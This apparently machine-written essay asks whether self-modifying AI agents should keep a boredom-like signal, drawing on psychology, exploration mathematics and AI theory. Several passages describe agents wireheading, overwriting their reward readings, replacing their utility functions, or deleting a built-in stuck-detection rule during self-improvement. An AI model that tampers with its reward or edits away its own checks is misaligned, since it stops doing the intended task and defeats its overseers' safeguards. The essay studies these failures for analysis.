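# Should self-modifying agents keep a functional analogue of boredom?

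## What a boredom signal is and what it means to edit one

Boredom arises in people, and probably in other animals, when an activity is no longer worth the attention it takes, and it pushes them to do something else. Some learning machines have a mechanism that does the same job. A self-modifying agent, meaning one whose actions can change its own decision procedure, drives or goals, could strengthen, weaken or delete that mechanism, and it is not obvious which it should do.

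*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. The agent ran the search, got a pair of coordinates, and then ran the identical search twice more without marking the server. Because the server was still unmarked, the repeated searches only returned the same coordinates. The model, Qwen3-8B, repeated at least one call in this way in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its whole history, and in 57.3% when it had to work from summaries of its older steps.

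Some agent software has a crude remedy for repetition. OpenHands, a platform for running coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that consists of fixed model weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold is a code repository that the agent revises from one generation to the next. In a hypothetical system that kept the stuck rule in such a repository, the agent could lower the threshold from four to two, raise it to four thousand, or delete the rule.

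The agent could also remove the stuck rule without having a motive to. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Self-Taught Optimizer, which takes its own program and a scoring function, has a language model write several candidate improvements, and keeps whichever scores highest. If the scoring tasks are short and easy, a version without the stuck rule might score highest.

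### An alarm and a push

In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou defines boredom by what it does. Anything that plays the same role counts as boredom, whatever it is made of, just as a chair can be made of wood or inflatable plastic. Boredom starts with unsatisfactory engagement, when the agent cannot keep its attention on what it is doing or no longer accepts what it takes to do so. If all goes well, the agent becomes engaged again, usually by moving to another activity and sometimes by finding a better way of looking at the old one. Elpidorou sums up what boredom pushes the agent to do as "Do something else!", which leaves open what that something else should be. His earlier essay for a general audience, *The quiet alarm* (2015), compares boredom to an alarm that comes with a shock.

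Both halves of the definition are necessary. The OpenHands flag is only an alarm until other code acts on it. A timer that moves an agent to a new task every ten minutes is only a push, and it would interrupt fruitful work as readily as a dead end. The definition also distinguishes boredom from related states. On Elpidorou's account, frustration pushes an agent to keep at the obstacle, so a program that retries a failed command is closer to frustrated than to bored. Apathy lacks the push, and fatigue commonly motivates rest, as Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2026) note in *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*.

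Psychologists still argue about what causes human boredom, with lost meaning, failing attention and missed opportunities as the main candidates. In *In search of boredom*, Danckert and Elpidorou (2023) try to cover all of these with a process in which the agent has a desired level of engagement, monitors its actual level, and compares the two. For an artificial agent, learning or reward can replace engagement. A boredom signal is then an internal state that rises when an activity stops yielding learning or reward, and that pushes the agent to switch activities. Each part of this process offers a separate edit. An agent could lower its desired level, disable the monitor, or leave both alone and stop the signal from affecting its behaviour.

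This definition doesn't require the state to be felt. Elpidorou allows that machines could have boredom because different mechanisms could fill the same role. Unpleasantness is part of what pushes people to change what they're doing, but a score penalty or an if-statement could have the same effect in a program. Whether an agent should keep the signal depends mostly on how the signal affects its behavior, which can be examined without first deciding whether machines feel anything.

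### Passing boredom, proneness and curiosity

Passing boredom is different from boredom proneness, the tendency to be bored by most things. Elpidorou compares the difference to that between pain and chronic pain. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022) report in *Same Same but Different* that passing boredom and proneness correlate only moderately, and that the reliable links to gambling and other harms are with proneness. They also mention the suspicion that proneness questionnaires partly measure how badly people cope with boredom.

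A self-modifying agent can edit its boredom signal in two ways. It can dismiss a single signal, as a person does to finish a tedious tax return, or it can change the threshold for all future signals. Raising that threshold from four repeats to four thousand, for example, would also affect tasks the agent has not yet encountered.

Boredom and curiosity can produce the same behaviour, but boredom pushes an agent away from a source of little information, while curiosity pulls it towards a specific gap in what it knows. The source of little information may be monotonous or pure noise, since neither gives a learner anything it can use. A patient who picks up a magazine in a waiting room is probably bored if any magazine would have done, and probably curious if the headline on the cover drew them in. *Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) likens boredom to hunger, which almost any food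 will satisfy, and curiosity to appetite, which is for something in particular.

Seiler and Dan also assign exploration to boredom and exploitation to curiosity. That fits awkwardly with machine learning, where designers add curiosity bonuses to make agents explore. The part of their account worth keeping is the distinction between boredom, which pushes an agent away from what it is doing, and curiosity, which pulls it toward something interesting. An agent with curiosity but no boredom will pursue something interesting when it finds it, but has no drive to leave a place where nothing interests it.

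### Exploration, reward and goals

Six terms from decision theory and machine learning recur in the dispute.

**Exploration** means trying options to learn about them, and **exploitation** means using the best option known so far. A courier who tests an unfamiliar street is exploring, and one who takes the usual route is exploiting.

**Intrinsic reward** is reward that a learner generates for itself, apart from the reward for its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent in a grid-world puzzle gets a small reward for each view it has not yet seen in that round, although the task itself rewards only reaching the goal.

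A **utility function** is the rule an agent uses to score possible histories of the world and prefer one to another. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define a history as the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. They give the example of a chess program whose utility at each step equals the reward it has just received for legal moves and wins.

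**Wireheading** is obtaining the reward or satisfaction signal by tampering with its source instead of doing what it was meant to reward. The grid world in *AIXIjs* (2017) has a tile that lets the agent overwrite its own reward reading with the largest number the software allows, about 10<sup>16</sup>. Exploiting a badly designed reward is a wider category. Metoyer distinguishes an agent that repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again for the reward, which exploits a real event in its world, from one that presses a button to reset its own needs, which is wireheading. Usage varies, and Everitt and colleagues apply the word only to tampering with incoming evidence or reward, which excludes an agent rewriting its own utility function.

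**Goal stability** is the persistence of an agent's aims through learning and self-modification. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A version with stable goals doesn't use the bug, because its successor would no longer try to win at chess. Only some agent designs behave this way.

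### Three places where the signal can sit

Deleting the boredom signal can mean at least three different things, because the signal can be a rule for switching activities, a preference about histories, or a reading that the agent tries to maximise.

Take the switching rule. Here boredom belongs to the decision procedure and says nothing about what the agent wants. The stuck flag is one example, and a robot in *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity* (2017) is a richer one. Before it carries out a task, the robot chooses among several preparatory behaviours, and its designers measure how undecided that choice is with a normalised entropy, H, which runs from 0 (one behaviour has all the probability) to 1 (all are equally likely). The robot counts as bored with probability

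p(bored) = 1 − βH

and may then refuse to carry out the task. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how "immune" the robot is to boredom. With four behaviours, β at 1 and an even spread, H is 1 and the robot is never bored. Let one behaviour rise to 97% with the others at 1% each, and H falls to about 0.12, which makes the chance of boredom about 88%.

Even with β at its maximum, the robot still tires of whatever it has mastered, so deleting the boredom means rewriting the formula or removing the refusal. The formula also handles hopeless tasks badly. If every behaviour fails, the probabilities stay even and H stays high, so the robot carries on although it has nothing to learn. A better signal would track learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve, instead of confidence. An agent might therefore have good reason to edit its switching rule without wanting to remove it.

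An agent that deletes a switching rule keeps all its goals but loses one method of deciding when to stop. That is a loss by its own standards unless another part of its decision procedure determines when to stop.

A boredom signal can instead be part of the utility function, as a preference for varied histories. The preference has to be about histories because a single moment can't be repetitive. Suppose an agent has ten steps to fill. Doing its highest-scoring task ten times gives 1 point per step, for a total of 10. Doing five different tasks twice each gives 0.9 points per step, for a total of 9. If the utility function also gives a bonus of 0.3 the first time the agent does each kind of task, the totals become 10.3 and 10.5, so the agent prefers variety. Without the bonus, it prefers repetition. Removing the bonus therefore changes what the agent wants rather than how well it can get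 it, and its original utility function would rate its new choices as worse.

Something wanted as a means (instrumental value) may also come to be wanted for itself (terminal value). *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) suggests that evolution gave people a taste for novelty because it made our ancestors explore, and that we now seek novelty for its own sake.

The remaining possibility is a received signal whose value the agent tries to maximise. Metoyer's grid-world agent works this way. It has three needs (to see new views, to grasp objects, to open doors), each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and creeps upwards until a suitable event relieves it. Metoyer does not call the first need boredom, but it behaves like boredom, rising while the agent sees nothing new. The total drive D is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the reward at each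 step is the fall in the drive:

r<sub>t</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>

A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Ignoring the need's slow growth, that takes it from 0.5 to 0.4 and its square from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a reward of 0.09. In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that sets all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.75, even though it hasn't seen, grasped or opened anything.

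Deleting the boredom signal is hard to distinguish from wireheading here. If the agent could permanently freeze its needs at zero, it would immediately get all the relief that the signal could ever provide. The agent's incentive depends largely on the signal's sign, though. If boredom is a penalty, the agent gains reward by silencing the signal, but if boredom is the absence of a novelty bonus, silencing the signal loses reward, and the agent would gain by faking the bonus instead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another route, in which the agent changes the code that computes its reward, whereas Metoyer's agent changes only the need levels that the code reads.

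Agents of these three designs could look the same from outside, since all of them leave a stale task. They differ in what they gain if they can set their boredom reading to zero and keep it there. The agent with a switching rule gains nothing directly and may get stuck later. The agent that prefers varied histories also gains nothing, because changing the reading doesn't make its history more varied. The agent that optimises the reading itself may gain a good deal. Real agents can mix these designs, and people almost certainly do.

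There are four views on what a self-modifying agent should do with its boredom signal: keep it as a tool, replace it with explicit calculation of when to explore, keep it as something valuable in itself, or remove or limit it. Elpidorou (2020) raises the worry behind the last view in *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, where he suggests that a bored AI could in theory become self-destructive or even sadistic. The views differ on whether the signal prevents fixation (staying with an activity or plan after it has stopped serving the agent's goal), whether an agent that can edit the signal would keep it, whether it protects against wireheading, and whether it endangers the agent's other goals.

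## The case for keeping it: a learner without boredom gets stuck

An agent that always does what has produced the most reward so far never finds out when something else starts to produce more. Studying its current task more closely doesn't help, because the information it lacks is somewhere else. Those who favor keeping the boredom signal argue that a learner needs something to make it leave an activity that still works tolerably well, and that boredom does this in people.

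### Theories of what boredom regulates

In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) start from theories that link emotions to the state of a person's goals. Happiness goes with reaching a goal, anger with a blocked goal that is still within reach, sadness with a lost goal, and anxiety with a threatened one. These theories explain how people pursue goals, but not why they drop a goal they have neither reached nor lost. Bench and Lench argue that this happens because all emotions fade. As the feeling attached to a goal weakens, there is less to gain from persisting, and boredom then pushes the person towards a different goal. For example, a driver who is late for a meeting is angry at the traffic at first, but eventually the anger fades, and she gets bored and stares at the wreck by the side of the road.

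On this theory, any change can relieve boredom, even an unpleasant one. Bench and Lench think unpleasant changes can be useful too, because someone has to cross a dangerous river to learn what is on the other side. They say the theory still needs to be tested by experiment. Literature searches had found about 128 articles on each of happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger, but only 12 experimental articles on the effects of boredom.

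Danckert and Elpidorou think the pull of novelty explains only part of boredom. Regular family meals are familiar but still mean something to people, while experimental art can be new and tedious. They also think boredom can't be fully explained by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. There is some good evidence for the opportunity cost view, including an experiment in which people in a room with a half-finished Lego puzzle they weren't allowed to touch were more bored than people in an empty room. But effort and fatigue also rise with opportunity cost, so the cost alone can't be what makes a state boredom. Danckert and Elpidorou therefore settled on the gap between desired and actual engagement, which can arise when a task is too easy or too hard.

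Elpidorou's *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis* turns this idea into a control system, much like a thermostat that switches on the heater when the room is colder than its setting. Unlike a thermostat, which only reacts and keeps the setting someone gave it, allostatic regulation also anticipates trouble and can change the setting. For example, someone who remembers being bored in last week's meeting brings a book to this one.

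Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) use the moving set point to explain why some people are prone to boredom in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*. If experience raises the level of engagement a person expects, fewer activities reach it, and seeking stronger stimulation may raise it further. They also cite evidence that boredom arises both above and below the set point. When people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won every round or lost every round, the most bored were those who felt they had a great deal of control or very little.

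A moving set point complicates the case for keeping boredom, because a learner could also become content with very little. Philosophers call a version of this the dark-room problem. If brains work to make their predictions come true, an animal should find a dark, silent room, where it can predict everything, and stay there. Elpidorou replies that the expectations behind boredom are also desires. Animals want more engagement than the room offers, so it bores them. He admits that this leaves the desires themselves unexplained, and adds that an organism that did want so little would not be bored there. That is a serious gap for an agent that can edit its own desires, because it could make itself content with the dark room. He also sketches another reply, in which the creature responds to whether its engagement is improving as well as to whether it is high enough. A room that never improves would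 then become boring even to a creature with low standards.

### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

These theories describe a regulator without saying how strong its push should be at a given moment. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, supply a quantity. They give each action an ordinary value Q, the reward that the agent expects from it on present knowledge, and add the value of information (VOI), the extra reward that the agent can expect later because of what the action teaches it:

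Q<sub>VOI</sub> = Q + VOI, where VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the agent's later choices become, on average, once it has seen the result. Need is how many such choices it expects to make, with distant ones counting for less. In this model, boredom is the sense that another activity would have a higher Q<sub>VOI</sub> than the current one. It can grow because the agent has nothing left to learn from the current task, or because the alternatives have become more worth checking.

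Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the second case with a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payout goes up or down by 1 with equal probability every round, whether or not anyone plays it. An agent that starts on the steady machine and chooses by Q alone never switches, because its best guess about the drifting machine stays at 0 even if the actual payout has climbed to 10.

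The range of possible payouts keeps widening, though. After two rounds, the drifting machine pays 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2, and −2 with probability 1/4. If the agent tries it and gets 2, it can switch and earn 1 more per round than before. If not, it goes back. The Gain is therefore 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The agent loses 1 on average by trying the machine, because it gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0. If it has three more choices after this one, the VOI is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 it loses by trying.

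After four rounds, the drifting machine pays 4 with probability 1/16 and 2 with probability 1/4. The Gain is now 3 × 1/16 + 1 × 1/4, or about 0.44, and with three more choices to come, the VOI is about 1.3. The agent should now try the drifting machine, although the steady machine hasn't changed.

The Need term accounts for a 2014 finding by Robert Wilson and colleagues that people explore more in longer games. With ten choices still to come instead of three, the VOI after only two rounds would already be 2.5, so agents should explore more. The finding fits the idea that people weigh the value of information, but it doesn't by itself show that they do so through boredom.

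Agrawal and colleagues explain mental fatigue in a parallel way. An agent can also learn offline, by replaying past experience and working out what follows from it. Resting rats seem to do this when cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in the order of a route through a maze. Replay has a Gain and a Need of its own, but it takes time in which the agent earns nothing:

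value of replay = γ<sup>τ</sup> × (Gain × Need) − (1 − γ<sup>τ</sup>) × V

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward one step later, τ is the time a replay takes relative to an action, and V is what the agent expects to earn if it acts at once. When the result is positive, the agent should stop and replay, and fatigue is the feeling that goes with this. A simulated agent learning its way through a grid did no replay on its first trial, when it knew nothing about the rewards. It replayed a lot once it had found the reward but not yet worked out the best routes, and stopped replaying when it had mastered the task.

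Fatigue should therefore be worst in hard, half-learned tasks, and boredom in tasks that are easy or hopeless. But Agrawal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a boring task raised people's fatigue ratings more than an effortful one did. Still, the distinction matters to an agent considering deleting boredom and relying on fatigue. Replay wouldn't help the agent at the steady slot machine, because its memory doesn't show what the other machine pays now.

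### What bored people do

Geana, Wilson and colleagues ran three experiments on Princeton students for *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016). In the first, 25 students guessed which number between 0 and 100 a virtual machine would produce next, and earned more points for closer guesses. They played 24 games of 30 rounds and regularly rated how bored they were. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In the rest, the screen showed the number before the student guessed.

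Students rated the games that showed the answer as the most boring, the random games as less boring, and the learnable games as the least boring. They were also less bored in games where their errors changed more from round to round, and these changes accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

The second experiment gave 20 students a button to leave a game and start another. Each game had up to 100 rounds, and students could earn a performance bonus of up to $7. Nobody played any game to the end. Students stayed longest in the learnable games. They were most likely to leave after one round when the game showed them the answer, even though those games paid best.

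Geana and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards exploration that is useful in the real world, where there is usually more to discover, but it didn't help in this experiment. A student who cared only about the bonus should have pressed the button until a game showed the answer, and then stayed for all 100 rounds. If the students left because they were bored (the researchers didn't ask them), an agent with the same aim would have earned more with its boredom signal off for the session.

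In the third experiment, 40 students spent twenty minutes on a version of the two-machine choice, knowing which task would follow. Those expecting to watch an entertaining educational video found the machines more boring than those expecting to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Students who were more bored explored more in games with six free choices, but not in games with one. This fits the Need term, since information is useless to someone with no choices left.

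But the video had no bearing on which machine was better, and the students couldn't get to it any sooner by exploring. Their boredom seems to have depended on how attractive the alternatives were overall, including one that was out of reach. The link between boredom and exploration is also only a correlation. The experimenters randomly assigned the second task but not how bored each student was, and something like low motivation could have made a student both more bored and more erratic.

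Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) removed reward altogether in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons, and each click showed a picture of an everyday object or played a spoken word. In the picture version with the greatest contrast between the buttons, one always produced the same picture, while the other drew at random from 449. Within a few dozen clicks, people were avoiding the monotonous button about 80% of the time. In a group of 53 students, those who reported more boredom tended to avoid it more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.32).

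Another experiment, with 148 participants, paired picture collections in 13 combinations of sizes. People preferred a collection of 8 over a single picture more strongly than they preferred 64 over 8, although the ratio is the same. Seiler and colleagues explain the difference with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is. If all pictures are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so the collections differ by 3 bits in both comparisons. But people respond to what they have seen. Someone who has clicked each button ten times has seen at most ten pictures from the collection of 64, which gives an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. What they have seen from the collection of 8 typically has an entropy of about 2.4 bits. The experienced difference is therefore at most 0.9 bits, compared with about 2.4 bits between the collection of 8 and the single picture.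 A model using only this experienced difference and each person's habitual preference for one side predicted up to 77% of choices.

The pictures came in random order, so neither button had a pattern to learn. People were avoiding sameness rather than seeking something they could learn from. Variety didn't cure their boredom. Participants' average boredom rose from 35% of the scale before the task to 91% after it, whichever buttons they chose.

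Together with the number-guessing games, where random numbers were less boring than known ones, this suggests that human boredom reacts more strongly to monotony than to noise. An agent with a faithful copy of human boredom might be too willing to watch random pictures.

### Schmidhuber's argument for building it in

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, encountered the problem of noise in machines long before these experiments. He wanted a program to explore its surroundings to improve its "world model", which predicts the result of each action. His earlier design rewarded the program whenever a prediction turned out wrong. The program looked for surprises, learned to predict them, stopped getting the reward and moved on. Schmidhuber described it as getting "bored" with what it could already predict. This design fails in a world with real randomness, because a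 program watching static on a screen is wrong at every step and keeps getting rewarded.

He rewarded improvement instead of error. A second module learns the model's expected error in each situation. The program's reward is the drop in that expected error after the model's latest training step, plus any reward from outside.

Suppose the program can watch a lamp that is always on, a screen of static, or a machine that follows a hidden rule. Its expected error stays at 0 for the lamp and at 0.5 for the static. For the machine, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.2, where it stays. The old design rewards error, so it gives 0.5 per step for watching static, forever. The new one rewards reductions in error, so it gives nothing for the lamp or the static, and 0.2, then 0.1, then nothing for the machine. The lamp and the static become dull because the program can't learn anything more from them,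 and so does the machine once the program has learned what it can.

Schmidhuber argues for boredom because training time is limited, and a learner wastes it both on what it already predicts well and on what it can't expect to predict better. In a test with 100 states, some of which reacted at random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster with boredom than with random exploration. The test compared boredom only with random exploration, so it shows that it helps to explore where there is something to learn, but not that other ways of finding those places would do worse.

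Boredom in Schmidhuber's sense is also only the absence of a reward. When the program predicts that none of its options will improve its model, it assigns them all the same value and depends on an occasional random action to take it somewhere else.

### From people to any learner

All of this makes it likely that boredom helps people leave activities that have stopped being informative. It doesn't show that every learner needs boredom, because everyone in the human experiments was able to get bored. To show that boredom is necessary, an experimenter would have to remove it, leave the rest of the learner unchanged, and see whether the learner gets stuck. This is possible with artificial learners but hardly with people.

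People have other signals of this kind besides boredom. Trudel and colleagues list effort and anxiety, and Elpidorou adds frustration, fatigue and stress. These might make up for some of what a person without boredom would lose, but probably not all of it. An easy, well-paid task that teaches nothing, like the steady slot machine, gives little cause for effort, anxiety or frustration. If boredom does something no other human feeling does, it is probably to get people out of comfortable situations like that one.

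A machine doesn't have to rely on the set of feelings that humans happen to have. Agrawal and colleagues mention a standard rule, the Upper Confidence Bound, that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option:

bonus = √(2 ln n / n<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of choices so far, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the agent has picked option i. After 100 choices, an option picked 90 times has a bonus of 0.32, and one picked 10 times has a bonus of 0.96. The agent therefore tries the neglected option unless the favourite looks better by more than 0.64. This simple rule keeps the agent from settling on one option for good.

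A defender of boredom could reply that the shrinking bonus is boredom under another name, since under Elpidorou's definition whatever plays the role of boredom counts as boredom. But then the claim that every learner needs boredom means only that every learner needs some way to leave, which few people would deny. That claim gives an agent no reason to keep its current signal rather than replace it with another that plays the same role.

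A boredom signal also suits some environments better than others. Human boredom evolved in conditions where alternatives were usually worth checking. When they aren't, it can lead people away from the better option, as with the students who left the best-paying games. Danckert and Elpidorou expect a similar trade-off in robots, with a capacity for boredom making them less efficient workers but more independent learners. A machine that inspects the same weld all day may work better without it.

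A better argument for keeping a distinct signal is that the alternative, working out the value of information exactly, takes a lot of computation. An agent would have to consider every result it might get and how each would change its later choices, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that this is intractable for most tasks. Schmidhuber (2010), in a later overview of his theory, also stresses that real learners have limited computing resources. An agent with such limits has good reason to keep a signal that is roughly right and easy to compute, at least until it has something that works better and that it has the resources to run.

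## The case for replacing it: a good planner can calculate when to explore

A capable planner may already have a better way than boredom to decide when to explore. It can estimate what it would gain and lose by looking elsewhere, and switch whenever the gain is larger. On this view, boredom is a rough substitute that animals need because they can't make this calculation, and an agent that can make it has no further use for boredom.

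### A maximiser that repeats itself

Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that a good planner can calculate when to explore without ever getting bored. He imagines an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some of its resources searching for better methods and the rest making paperclips with the best method it had found so far. It would search a lot at first, then search less and produce more as its discoveries became smaller, until it was repeating one method indefinitely. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for a similar reason, since they have less time left to use what they discover.

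In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an agent that wants tasty cheesecake and has to taste each recipe to know how good it is. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might use up one trying every plausible recipe, then turn the rest into the best cheesecake it had found. The example assumes that the agent's taste stays the same and that it doesn't value novelty for its own sake.

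Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculation can account for benefits nobody can foresee, such as treasure under a discoloured patch of soil. An agent could learn from past cases how often checking such oddities turns up something valuable, and then check them whenever that takes little effort. It might even do this better than people, whose curiosity evolved long before science. For a long time people were satisfied with Thor's anger as an explanation of lightning, and students are often bored by the mathematics that really explains it.

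Tim Tyler, replying to Yudkowsky in an online discussion, objected that boredom would emerge without anyone building it in, because getting stuck is a common way to fail at almost any goal and goal-directed agents will learn to avoid it. His example is a gold-mining agent that never gets bored of digging but does get bored of unprofitable research. Yudkowsky answered that the mathematics of exploring and exploiting produces nothing like human boredom. Tyler replied that human boredom approximates what an efficient search would do.

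Yudkowsky and Tyler mostly disagree about what should be called boredom. Tyler's miner will dig the same hole forever if digging remains worthwhile, much like the paperclip maker. Another participant in the discussion gave a case where the human feeling and the calculation lead to different choices: a professional poker player in a year-long losing streak should keep playing the best known strategy, however stale it feels. If either Yudkowsky or Tyler is right, a good enough planner doesn't need a separate boredom signal.

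Tyler's claim that useful boredom comes automatically is partly testable. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines, and rewarded it only for its winnings. The machines' odds changed every 30 rounds on average. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is always knowing the best machine, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for a standard exploration method. It did no better than chance when the odds changed every round, so that nothing it learned was useful later, or when the researchers cut its memory to a few dozen tokens.

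However, the model learned from records of random play, so the researchers had in effect done the exploring for it. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that agents trained to maximise total reward get stuck without exploring when exploring means giving up reward early on. Norman instead trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. So reward can teach an agent to explore, but it does not always do so.

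### What one try is worth

Suppose an agent has n steps left. A familiar option gives a reward of 0.6 per step. An untried option gives 0.9 per step with probability 0.2 and 0.3 per step otherwise, and trying it once reveals which.

On average, the try itself pays 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so it costs the agent 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18. With probability 0.2, the agent discovers an option that pays 0.3 more than the familiar one, and can use it for the remaining n − 1 steps. Otherwise, it goes back to the familiar option and has lost nothing further. The net value of trying is therefore

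0.2 × 0.3 × (n − 1) − 0.18 = 0.06 × (n − 1) − 0.18

With four steps left, this is exactly zero. With five it is 0.06, and with a hundred it is 5.76. The agent should try the new option only if it has at least five steps left.

The formula also determines when to try. Each step of delay lowers the value by 0.06, so if the try is worth making, the agent should make it immediately. With ten steps left, an immediate try is worth 0.36. A boredom signal that took five repetitions to build up would reduce that to 0.06, and one that took seven would make the try a net loss. After the try, the agent has nothing left to find out. If boredom made the agent keep returning to an option it knew yielded 0.3, it would lose another 0.3 on each visit.

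A signal that builds up slowly makes more sense when the world changes without the agent observing it. With the drifting slot machine of Agrawal and colleagues, for example, the value of checking the machine again rises with time. But a planner whose model includes the drift can calculate that increase too.

The calculation is also more selective than boredom or curiosity. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the best exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future reward. If a machine followed a hidden rule but never gave any reward, a planner that maximized only reward would ignore it, while Schmidhuber's program would study it for as long as the program's predictions improved.

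The general version of this calculation is called Bayes-optimal planning. The agent starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the different ways its world might work, and updates them as evidence comes in. It chooses actions by considering how each would change both the world and its own beliefs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is. The braking slows the first run but makes later runs faster.

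### Too many futures to consider

The example is easy because the agent learns everything it needs from one try. Now suppose each of two slot machines either wins or loses, and the agent doesn't know the odds. Every step has four possible outcomes (which machine, and whether it won), so there are about a million possible histories after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. The agent can take a shortcut with slot machines because only the number of wins and losses on each machine matters, not their order, which leaves 1,771 cases after twenty steps. When actions also change the agent's situation, the shortcut helps much less.

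According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable "even for tiny state spaces", because the number of possible beliefs has no limit. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites two results about the general problem of planning over beliefs. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. More computing power will let agents plan further ahead, but it won't make the exact calculation possible in general.

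Agents therefore have to approximate, and some approximations remove the incentive to explore that boredom was supposed to provide. *EUBRL* (2025) describes one shortcut, which is to plan as if the agent's current beliefs will never change. In the example above, such an agent would value the untried option at 0.42 per step and the familiar one at 0.6, so it would never try the new one, even with a million steps left. It needs some extra incentive to resolve its uncertainty, and that incentive, like boredom, is a simple signal used in place of a long calculation.

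Another approach is to shift much of the computation to training. *VariBASed* (2026) uses neural networks that take a lot of compute to train but can then approximate the agent's beliefs with little. This gives a self-modifying agent a realistic way to replace boredom, though the replacement is only as good as the training.

### A prior that rules out looking

More computing power would not help with a bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a program could simulate, updates these probabilities from experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. One would expect AIXI to manage without boredom if any agent could.

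Take any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as always playing the first slot machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that looks normal for as long as the agent follows the rule, but pays nothing forever after the agent first breaks it. They then mix this "hell" environment with all the others, using a small positive number ε:

probability of hell = 1 / (1 + ε), probability of everything else = ε / (1 + ε)

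Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that breaks the rule can expect 0 in the first case and at most 1 in the second. The expected value of breaking the rule is therefore at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will follow the rule as long as it expects more than ε from following it.

With ε at 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and expects at most 0.09 per step from disobeying. If the first machine gives a reward of 0.6, the agent will play it forever, even if the machine next to it gives 1. The agent learns to predict its own rewards correctly, but it never discovers its mistake, because an agent that obeys would get exactly the same results in the hell environment as in the normal ones.

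This is worse than ordinary pessimism. If the agent in the earlier example gave the untried option only a 1% chance of being good, it would still try that option with a hundred steps left, because a bad try would waste only one step. The dogmatic agent expects to lose everything if the try goes badly, so a longer future increases both its possible loss and its possible gain.

Leike and Hutter's priors are contrived. They call these priors unnatural themselves, although they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The problem also disappears in some environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided it plans far enough ahead. But their result still shows that optimal planning doesn't guarantee enough exploration, because a plan is optimal only relative to a prior, and under some priors the optimal plan is never to explore.

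Whether boredom would help depends on how it affects the agent's decisions. If it only subtracts from the agent's reward, the planner will treat it like any other penalty, and it would have to lower the expected reward from 0.6 to about 0.09 before the agent switched. A switching rule that overrides the planner would work immediately.

### Making the agent look anyway

Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration that doesn't depend on whether the agent expects it to increase its reward. The crudest version is an occasional random action. This works for simple slot machines, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that it can miss features of the world that appear only rarely. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp instead explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and lowers that threshold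 over time. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

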